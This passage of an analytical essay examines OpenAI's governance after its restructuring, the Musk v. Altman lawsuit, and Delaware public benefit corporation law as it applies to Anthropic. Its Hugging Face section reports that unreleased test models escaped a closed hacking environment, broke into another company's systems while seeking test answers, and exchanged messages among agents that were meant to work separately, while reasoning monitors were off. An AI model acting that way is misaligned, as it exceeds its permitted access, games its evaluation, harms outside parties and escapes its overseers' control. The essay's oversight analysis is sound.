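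The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model falls within the company's risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI also promised a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions, and Bonta was to receive a copy. The public has seen neither that contract nor the board resolution of September 2024 that sets out the committee's powers.

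OpenAI promised to publish the Charter as the principles by which the company would pursue its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the "key concessions" the office had won. The concession brought back the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that this promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

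OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. If OpenAI and Bonta disagree about the terms, a San Francisco court decides. This is much closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than anything in the Charter, because a named official can ask questions and a court can impose consequences. Even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, since they now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings to ask about them.

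Bonta said the concessions he obtained from OpenAI would ensure that it used its charitable assets for their proper purpose and that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

### What the public lost

The newsletter Obsolete reported that the regulators had conditionally let OpenAI "kill its profit caps". Under a cap of ten times the original investment, for example, an investor who put in $1 billion could take out at most $10 billion. If the stake came to be worth $50 billion, the other $40 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap cost investors nothing if OpenAI did moderately well, but it would have sent enormous sums to the nonprofit if OpenAI built something that took over much of the world's paid work.

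Whether the nonprofit made a good bargain depends on which of these futures arrives. If OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary technology company, 26% is worth far more than 2% plus a claim on profits above a cap that is never reached. If it builds AGI and far outpaces its rivals, the nonprofit will have given up most of the gains in the case for which its founders designed the cap. OpenAI's argument about many competing companies is a reasonable guess about which future is likelier, but it is a less convincing reason to give up the cap, because protection against an unlikely outcome can still be worth having.

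The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed over caution, which could influence its committee's decisions about releasing models. The nonprofit's 26% stake has a similar effect, because most of its wealth now depends on the success of the company it is supposed to restrain.

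The nonprofit also lost its direct management of the business and its exclusive claim to AGI. Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI. Under the old exclusion, OpenAI could have decided not to sell AGI.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's remaining control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Altman in 2023 might count as an attempt, but he was soon reinstated, which supports Weissman's view more than OpenAI's.

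### Delays, directors and a missing report

The best evidence against Weissman is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter was under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which quoted the transcript, accepted his account as an encouraging sign. His testimony shows that the committee's approval is more than a formality, but OpenAI has not said which models it held back, for how long or why, so the testimony doesn't show how the committee behaves when a delay would be expensive. The company may have agreed readily because it respected the committee, or because the committee asked for little. It is also not publicly known whether the delays came before or after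 the October 2025 agreements.

The committee's members work part-time. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly for grant-making, and had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that has to be able to overrule the company on safety, though he was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation has no obligation to do.

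The California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation can therefore demand more help if its committee is short of it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from autumn 2026, interprets the agreement as obliging the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the actual term is less specific.

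But nearly all the people who would make that demand also govern the company. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. So the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors was largely a power of nine people to remove themselves. OpenAI's main safeguard is annual training, given by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers, on the duties these directors owe to each body.

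The company also promised that most of its directors would be independent, and Altman is the only director who works there. But the company's board decides whether a director's other interests compromise their judgement. Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They included David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026 and run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Customers usually want good products soon, and a separate nonprofit board was supposed to resist that pressure, though a customer can still be a good supervisor.

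The agreement gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks early. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight.

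The scorecard called the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggested it was a public relations move after a summer of bad news. The numbers support the first criticism, since nine of eleven directors still served on both boards. But Christiano is a serious choice. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and a company that wanted a docile committee could have found someone more compliant. However, he and Kolter can halt a release only with the committee's authority, and they cannot dismiss anyone by themselves.

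It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has met the requirement to publish a yearly report. It had not published one by early September 2026, and there was no clear sign of one in early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI might argue about when the first one is due. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover how the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and how OpenAI would carry out the promise to stop and assist.

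Without that report, outsiders can check very little. Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty commitments in September and found OpenAI clearly compliant on five and potentially non-compliant on three. On eight others, including the meetings with the attorneys general, it presumed compliance because nothing public showed otherwise.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI, as reported by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days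 before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain pieced together a timeline, largely from what OpenAI and its researchers later disclosed:

- In May, a team noticed that AI agents which were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required".
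- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the weakness and resumed the tests three days later.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it.
- On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its models had done it.

About 700 agents had taken part. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published a technical report in late August, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI admitted that its monitors of models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. It promised new safeguards and slowed some training while it introduced them. Anthropic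 and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI or its legal structure. Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's case the most serious.

The committee's public role began after the attack, when it oversaw the review. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings between May and July, or whether the committee had any say in the decision to resume testing. The committee made a serious mistake if it knew about the warnings and let the tests go on. If it didn't know, it could not have intervened, and the agreement may help explain why it didn't know. Kolter has a right to see what the company's directors see, but that right would not have helped him if employees never told the directors about the messages and the crash.

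The incident also fell outside the power that OpenAI and the attorneys general had described most clearly, the committee's ability to halt a model's release, because these models had not been released. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development" and can require the company to reduce risks, so it could probably have insisted on better containment or a pause in testing. But it would have needed to know about a problem inside the laboratory long before any model came to it for approval.

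Not For Private Gain listed the incident as a possible breach of the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security. That goes further than the evidence. The rule applies to the company's directors, but staff seem to have made the decisions in the timeline. It also covers what directors consider, not how well they judge a danger, so a director who thought only of humanity but badly underestimated the risk would not have broken it. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need minutes, messages or testimony showing the directors' reasons.

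### How the states responded

On 3 August fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI and told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, one of the fifteen, then opened its own investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. OpenAI replied that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported. When the report came out, Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details" and launched a Senate inquiry, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

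Alabama has no special role in supervising OpenAI's nonprofit and acted under laws that apply to any business. Bonta's office, by contrast, had a signed agreement and a right to regular meetings with OpenAI's managers. Teri Olle of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had already urged him in May 2026 to "revisit his agreement" before OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project.

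Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He blamed the attack on the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), and accused it of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has yet ruled on either accusation.

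The lawsuit shows that Bonta was willing to confront a company whose restructuring he had allowed a year earlier. The quarterly meetings had apparently not given him what he needed, since he resorted to a subpoena and then complained of obstruction. A state could make accusations like these against any AI company, whether or not a charity controlled it. A court would test the restructuring agreements more directly if it had to decide what counts as a safety decision, or if it ordered OpenAI to disclose what its committee knew before July.

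Much therefore depends on who is attorney general. OpenAI and California can end their agreement at any time if both consent in writing, without asking the public whose interests it protects.

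## Musk v. Altman and who can sue over a promise to humanity

If Bonta and OpenAI ended their agreement, members of the public would have little chance of getting a court to restore it. OpenAI's charity exists to benefit humanity, so everyone has the same interest in it, and courts generally refuse to hear a claim that anyone could bring equally well. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, got as far as a jury trial because he had also given it about $38 million. He sued in August 2024 and lost in May 2026, when the jury found that he had waited too long.

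### Who may sue on a charity's behalf

The rule that stops the public from suing exists to protect charities. A cancer charity has to choose between paying for research and paying for nurses. If anyone who might one day have cancer could sue over that choice, the charity would spend its donations on lawyers, and two plaintiffs might demand opposite things on behalf of the same patients.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let trustees sue as well, partly because relying on one official was impractical. The court still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it worried mainly about suits from the general public, since trustees were "few in number" and already responsible for the charity's affairs. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the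 federal judge in Musk's case, recounted this history in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw.

People who run a charity can lose the right to sue when they leave. California's statute on self-dealing, which covers transactions in which a director has a personal financial stake, lets a charity's current directors, officers and members sue if they bring the attorney general into the case. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis had left in 2023, so Gonzalez Rogers found in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that neither could sue under the statute. By the same logic, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost the right to bring this kind of suit when they left the board in November 2023.

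Donors usually cannot sue either, as Latsonas noted, but California's courts have relaxed that rule. In 2005 a state appeal court let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over money it had given for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The university had taken the money and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, once expressly denied donors standing to sue. Its 2012 edition grants it, on the grounds that society has an interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations and in better enforcement.

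Gonzalez Rogers followed that trend and held that Musk could sue. OpenAI objected that he had given most of the money through intermediary funds, which legally owned it before passing it on. She rejected that argument because accepting it would mean that only an official could enforce a great many charitable gifts.

Even under this generous rule, a donor must have given for a specific purpose, since a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. A donor who agreed terms with the founders by email may be able to prove such a purpose, but someone who put $20 in a collection tin almost never can. In Grant and Keohane's terms, donor standing helps some of the people who entrusted the charity with something, but not people whom the charity merely affects.

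### What the founders told Musk

No signed document set out the terms of Musk's gifts, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a laboratory whose technology a foundation would own and use "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." In April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI so that AI's power would not be controlled by "any one company or person".

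By 2017 the founders doubted that donations would pay for AGI, and Musk suspected the others of wanting a business. That September he told them either to leave and start something else or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave a similar assurance. In November, however, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a "b-corp" (a business with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He added that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

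These notes are the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, though Brockman was still working through his thoughts when he wrote them. OpenAI did not announce a for-profit subsidiary until March 2019, a year after Musk left the board. The same court papers show that Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk demanded control and stopped funding OpenAI when they refused.

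OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's donations had no conditions attached, The Decoder (2026) reported. In its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. OpenAI countersued in April 2025. According to Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*, it complained that Musk had tried to harm it through social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid" for its assets, referring to his offer of about $97 billion in February 2025. The judge let the counterclaims proceed but postponed them to a later phase of the case.

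### From 26 claims to two

Musk's amended complaint contained 26 claims, some on behalf of Zilis or his AI company, xAI. Most of the rulings in the table come from Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) and her order of January 2026.

| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Breach of an express contract | Judge dismissed it, because the emails did not amount to one |
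| False advertising | Judge dismissed it, partly because Musk had helped to write the public statement he complained about |
| Self-dealing, and breach of directors' duties to OpenAI | Judge dismissed both, because Musk and Zilis could no longer sue on OpenAI's behalf |
| Racketeering | Judge dismissed it, but allowed Musk to try again |
| Fraud | Judge found enough evidence for a trial, but it was no longer in the case when the trial opened |
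| Breach of charitable trust | Jury found it too late |
| Unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at Musk's expense) | Jury found it too late |
| Microsoft's help with the alleged breach of duty | Failed along with the claims against OpenAI |
| Antitrust | Judge postponed it to a later phase |

Musk had also asked the judge to stop the restructuring during the case. She refused in March 2025, calling it "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a trust. But she wrote that if there was a trust, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and that using the public's money to turn a charity into a business does "significant and irreparable harm". The money was partly the public's because donors to a charity get a tax deduction. She offered an early trial on the trust claim. The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October, before any court had decided whether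 the trust existed.

By January 2026 the dispute was mainly about two conditions Musk said he had attached to his money: that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, and that it be open source, meaning that others could freely use its technology. Gonzalez Rogers thought there was evidence on both sides and left the question for trial.

### A verdict about dates

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Fortune (2026) reported beforehand that the jury's verdict would be advisory, so the judge could have rejected it. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the restructuring undone.

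On 18 May, while the jury deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers began hearing evidence on what OpenAI should pay if it lost. Musk's expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say the jurors had finished, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They had deliberated for less than two hours. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported that they needed to answer only two of the eight questions on their form.

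Both answers concerned the statute of limitations, which sets the deadline for bringing a claim. The period starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so that claim was too late if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before 5 August 2021. He had two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so the cutoff for that claim was 5 August 2022. The American Bazaar gave a third cutoff, 14 November 2021, for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added to the case exactly three years later.

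News reports differ on how the Microsoft claim ended. The Daily Journal reported that the jury found the claim was also filed too late, whereas Law360 reported in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* that the jurors didn't need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach. On both accounts, the jury never judged Microsoft's conduct.

OpenAI had plenty of evidence on timing. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk then asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk argued that he had understood the change only gradually and did not grasp its full extent until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He had some support for this, since nothing in the court papers suggests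 that Altman told him how high the profit cap was or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. But in The Ringer's view (2026), this account made little impression on the jury.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed both claims against OpenAI "as untimely", Fortune (2026) reported. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quoted his warning against "creating a precedent to loot charities". *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that his lawyers were preparing the appeal later that month, but press reports do not make clear whether they have filed it. The judge suggested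 that he would struggle on appeal, because when Musk knew something is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact.

### What the verdict left undecided

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters that the decision was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He was partly right, because the jurors had to decide what Musk knew and when, and they disbelieved his account. Savitt also called OpenAI "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", but that was his own view. The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, or whether it had kept to its mission.

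Musk's lateness doesn't count in OpenAI's favour on those questions either. His 2020 complaint about Microsoft helped to defeat him because it showed that he already thought OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. A man who believes his business partner has been stealing, but does nothing for six years, may lose his right to sue, but his delay doesn't settle whether the partner stole anything.

The verdict doesn't prevent a state attorney general from bringing a case about OpenAI's charitable duties, because neither Bonta nor Jennings was a party to the claims the jury decided. However, both had promised not to oppose the restructuring. The ruling that a donor can sue may help future plaintiffs in California, though other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and an appeals court could reject her view.

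Musk could have won everything he asked for without settling whether an AI company has the authority to decide for humanity. The court would have enforced the conditions he said he had put on his gifts, including the one about open source. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to use might be good for humanity or very bad for it, and we can't tell which from a donor's wishes.

### A competitor as humanity's representative

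Musk's suit supports the argument in *Holt* that private plaintiffs can usefully add to an attorney general's work. He could afford years of litigation against one of the world's most valuable companies, and his lawyers could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. That is how the public learned about Brockman's notes. It also learned that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received any profits above the cap, and that Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Kolter's testimony about delayed models and Sutskever's about the board also came from the suit. The attorneys general had spent a year reviewing OpenAI without making any of this public.

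But Musk also had a lot to gain, because a court order that disrupted OpenAI's leadership or finances would have helped xAI, the competitor he founded in 2023. Time (2026) reported that Savitt told the jury it was too late to "gin up something to harm a competitor". Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI's assets during the case made it harder to believe that he simply wanted a charity to keep them, and Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the offer weakened his claim of irreparable harm.

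His other lawsuits fit the same pattern. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Two of his companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market, and a Texas jury will hear that case in March 2027, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). In July 2026 he won an order that could revive his antitrust claims in the original case, Swift and Wilts reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (2026).

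A selfish motive doesn't make an accusation false, and competitors often have the best reason to look for wrongdoing. The more serious problem is that the case came to depend on Musk's own history. The jury heard three weeks of evidence about a charity meant for everyone, then decided the matter on what Musk, one donor, had known. OpenAI was also ready to argue that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff. If he had settled, he could have chosen the terms without consulting anyone he claimed to be protecting. In an American class action, where one person sues on behalf of a large group, the court must first check that the plaintiff will represent the others adequately, but there is no such check when a donor sues a charity.

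California has a procedure that could supply one. A private person can ask the attorney general for "relator status", which is permission to sue in the public's name, and the attorney general can take over the suit if it goes wrong. Musk and Zilis asked Bonta for this status and had received no answer by March 2025. He may have been right not to let a competitor sue in the public's name, but somebody with less to gain could make the same request.

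## What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

Relator status is useful only where there is a charity to protect. OpenAI has its Foundation, but no charity controls Anthropic, so anyone who wants to hold Anthropic's directors to its mission has to start with Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. That law also governs OpenAI's business. Delaware created this type of corporation in 2013, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in eight short sections.

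### The stated benefit and the balance

A PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines a public benefit very broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on any category of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. A company could name violin lessons for the children of one village, or help for everyone alive. The founders choose the benefit, and the statute contains no test of whether it is worthwhile or whether the company is likely to deliver it.

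Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's stated benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This wording assumes that Anthropic will develop advanced AI. A board could at least argue under OpenAI's 2018 Charter that the mission had succeeded if somebody else developed it. An Anthropic director who wanted the company to stop development permanently would have to rely on the word "responsible", or on the interests of the people the company affects.

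Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. It gives the three no weights or order of priority. OpenAI's certificate is stricter on safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission. For a company that makes advanced AI, the people materially affected could be nearly everyone, and their interests conflict, since the same model might find a cure for one person's disease and take another person's job.

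Directors of a conventional Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may look after other people only as a means to that end. Cook (2026), a judge of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, set out this simpler duty in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* before explaining how a PBC differs.

This still leaves directors a lot of room. Any Delaware company's board may hold back a model that might help a terrorist, on the grounds that an attack would ruin the company's reputation. But suppose the directors are confident that nobody would ever trace the attack to their model, and that the delay will cost shareholders $5 billion. A conventional board would struggle to justify the delay as good for shareholders, while a PBC's board can justify it on the grounds that people might die.

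### A duty that nobody outside can claim

Section 365 also provides that directors have no duty "to any person" because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Directors must weigh outsiders' interests, but they owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. On Hohfeld's account, the person who is owed a duty holds the corresponding claim, so outsiders have no claim to have their interests weighed.

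The rule spares directors endless lawsuits, as the limits on suing charities do. But an attorney general can sue a charity on the public's behalf, and the PBC rules give nobody that job. Outsiders keep whatever rights they have under other laws, so a person injured by a product can still sue over the injury. She can't sue under the PBC rules on the ground that the directors gave her safety too little weight.

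The law protects directors well from shareholders too. A director's decision about the balance satisfies her duties if it is informed, she has no conflict of interest, and it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, unless it would at a conventional company. A director with a billion dollars in Anthropic shares could therefore vote to release a lucrative model without losing this protection merely because she owns them.

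Delaware companies may also put a clause in their certificates that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. For the purposes of such a clause, a PBC director's failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, provided she has no conflict of interest. Unless the company's certificate sets a stricter rule, a court might block a decision by a director who never considered the mission, but she would probably not have to pay damages.

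### A report to shareholders

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board set, the standards the board chose to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how the company did.

The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, unless its certificate or bylaws require this. The PBC rules set no penalty for a late or empty statement. Anthropic's statements will probably become public anyway, since a listed company can hardly keep secret a document it sends to all its shareholders. But a board could report how many safety papers its researchers published and leave out how often its models misbehaved. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to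 pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

In Bovens's terms, the shareholders are the forum, but they have money at stake in the conduct they are judging.

### Who can sue, in numbers

Under section 367, even shareholders can't sue over the balance unless they together hold at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

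Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, the day before trading was due to begin on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Two per cent of that is $30 billion, so the $2 million limit applies. At $83 a share, a plaintiff would need 24,097 shares, or roughly one in every 750,000. If the price doubled, 12,049 shares would be enough.

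The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares, and with a hypothetical small listed company. It uses the value of OpenAI implied by the Foundation's stake in October 2025.

| Company | Value | 2% of the shares | What plaintiffs need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (listed) | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at $83 |
| OpenAI Group PBC (unlisted) | About $500 billion | About $10 billion | About $10 billion |
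| Small listed PBC | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Listing its shares therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. A group of 241 people could bring a case together if each held 100 shares, worth a total of $8,300 per person at the offer price. At OpenAI, only the Foundation and other very large shareholders could sue.

Suppose Anthropic releases a model that helps someone poison a town's water supply. A pension fund on another continent with $2 million of Anthropic's shares could claim that the directors failed to weigh the town's interests, but a resident hospitalized by the poison who owns no shares could not. Buying shares afterward probably wouldn't help her, because Delaware generally requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit to have owned shares when the directors made the decision. Such cases are usually derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf.

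A campaign group could buy $2 million of shares in advance and would then have standing to argue that the directors were neglecting humanity, but only as an investor. Another investor with the same holding could argue that the directors were being too careful. Either would then have to get past the safe harbour, as some shareholders of a student lender found in July 2026.

### *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*

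MPower Financing is a Delaware PBC that lends money to international students to study in the United States. At the start of 2025 it was running short of cash. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by 31 January, and it had failed to raise the money from new investors. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, had already lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its shares.

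The day before the deadline, the firms offered another $20 million. In return they wanted the right to convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price they later raised to $2.25. MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50 each. The conversion would give the two firms nearly 85% of the company and cut everyone else's stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

MPower's board left the decision to three directors who had no stake in the deal. They hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, who invited other offers. A group of existing shareholders proposed to raise $20 million instead, but the adviser turned them down. Shareholders with more than half the stock then asked for a vote on the deal, but the three directors approved it on 28 March without one.

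Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the three directors for breach of duty, and the two firms for helping them. The shareholders relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case under which directors who sell control of a company must get the best price reasonably available for its shareholders. No Delaware court had decided whether that rule applies to a PBC.

Lawyers often use *Revlon* to mean both a duty on directors to get the best price and a standard for how closely courts review a sale of control, but Cook treated the two separately. He concluded that the duty cannot bind a PBC's directors, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. Courts review a sale of control more closely than usual because even honest directors may have mixed motives. Cook thought this closer review might still apply to a PBC, perhaps with the court asking whether the directors'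 balancing was within the range of reasonableness. He called it "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and left open whether it governed the case.

Cook could leave the question open because the safe harbour defeated the claim. The plaintiffs conceded that they had no facts to show gross negligence and that the three directors were independent. They complained that the directors should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerns only the shareholders' money. Cook held that plaintiffs who claim a PBC's directors were badly informed must allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three of the interests they have to balance. A sensible person could also have approved the deal, since it gave MPower cash that it urgently needed.

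The plaintiffs eventually argued that the directors had done no balancing at all, but they first raised this in a written brief, offered no facts to support it, and had never used their legal right to ask for the company's records. Cook dismissed the case for good. The claim against the two firms failed too, because the safe harbour treats directors as having met their duties, so there was no breach for the firms to have assisted.

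The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that the court had held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not maximise shareholder value. Cook stated his conclusion that way, and the text of the statute strongly supports it, but the decision didn't depend on it. Given the plaintiffs' concessions, the safe harbour would probably have ended the case even if *Revlon* had applied in full, so a later judge could treat the passage as non-binding. The result depended on the safe harbour ruling, not on the idea of "PBC" scrutiny, and Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* points out that the court never worked out what such scrutiny would look like.

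The foreign students whom MPower exists to serve had almost no part in the dispute. The shareholders sued over their own losses, and the directors won without having to show that they had considered the students. They may have considered them carefully, and an insolvent lender would not have helped any student, but the court did not need to find out. The equivalent at an AI company would be a board that sold control to its largest creditors and never had to explain what it expected them to do with the models.

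The ruling could matter more for a board that wants to refuse a sale. In the ABC News report, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. On Cook's reasoning, the directors of a PBC could refuse such an offer for an AI laboratory if they thought the buyer would be reckless, but they could also accept it.

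### How a company leaves

Until July 2020, a Delaware company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) describes the amendments that abolished this requirement, along with a special right for dissenting shareholders to have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. A majority of the outstanding shares is now enough for either change, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). As the title of Potter Anderson's note suggests, lawyers mostly welcomed the amendments as a way to get more companies to become PBCs, but the amendments made it just as easy to stop being one.

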